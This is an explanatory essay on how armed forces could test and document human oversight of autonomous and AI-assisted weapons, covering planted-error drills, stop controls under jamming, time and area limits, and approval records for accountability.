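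An army could test how well a commander reviews targets by planting known errors in an exercise, such as a school marked as a barracks, and counting how many the commander catches at different speeds. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into scans of luggage. If a commander catches 80 percent of planted errors at ten targets an hour but only 20 percent at a hundred, the army knows roughly how fast that commander can work before the review stops being useful. It could then add staff, slow the pace, or admit that the weapon is attacking with little supervision.

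The share of planted errors that officers catch would be better evidence about oversight than a survey of how much the commander trusts the weapon or how much the troops trust the commander. It may overstate how many real errors officers would catch, because real errors may be harder to spot and officers are more alert when they expect a test.

### Stop controls

Many American soldiers have said they want an emergency stop on any lethal autonomous weapon. This is an obvious safeguard for a ground robot with a working link, but designers of a drone that may be jammed have to decide whether it should continue its attack when the link fails. The commander can't stop it if it continues, but if it breaks off, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer.

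Limits on time and area are a partial solution because they work even when nobody can contact the drone. A drone that shuts itself down after ten minutes, or at a river, can do less harm. The commander must choose the limits before launch, so they don't help if the commander has misread the map. Area limits also require the drone to determine its position, which jamming can prevent.

The Cipher Brief suggests that armed forces write a short statement for each type of mission, explaining where humans will be involved, why, and what the force gives up in speed or safety. It would keep humans in the loop for slow, high-stakes decisions and allow supervised autonomy for defence against mass drone attacks. Such statements would at least stop officials from promising human control in general when they mean quite different amounts of it for different weapons. The proposal doesn't say how to handle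 attacks that are both urgent and dangerous to civilians, where the public most wants a human to decide.

### Records of who approved what

After the Minab strike, members of Congress had to write to the defence secretary to ask whether a human had verified the target. A good record would let investigators answer this quickly. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces must plan from the start how to document what commanders intended and who is responsible for civilian harm, because accountability can't depend on an operator's last click under fire.

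Investigators cannot tell from a list of approvals alone whether a captain checked the software's recommendations. If the captain approved 500 of 500, the software may have been excellent or the captain may not have been looking. Investigators would also need to know what was on the screen, how long the captain had, which version of the software was running and whether anyone objected. For an autonomous weapon, they would need the search area, the time limit and the test results that the commander saw before launch, since there may be no later approval to record.

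Such records could help prevent future mistaken strikes by showing that commanders catch fewer errors when they work above a certain pace. But they may also make officers too cautious, so that some reject good targets to protect themselves. The records will do little for public trust if the army keeps them secret.

What the log records also affects who gets the blame. If it contains only the captain's name and the time of approval, an inquiry will probably blame the captain. If it also shows that headquarters had ordered the unit to clear a hundred targets an hour, leaving 36 seconds for each, the inquiry can ask who at headquarters thought 36 seconds was enough time.
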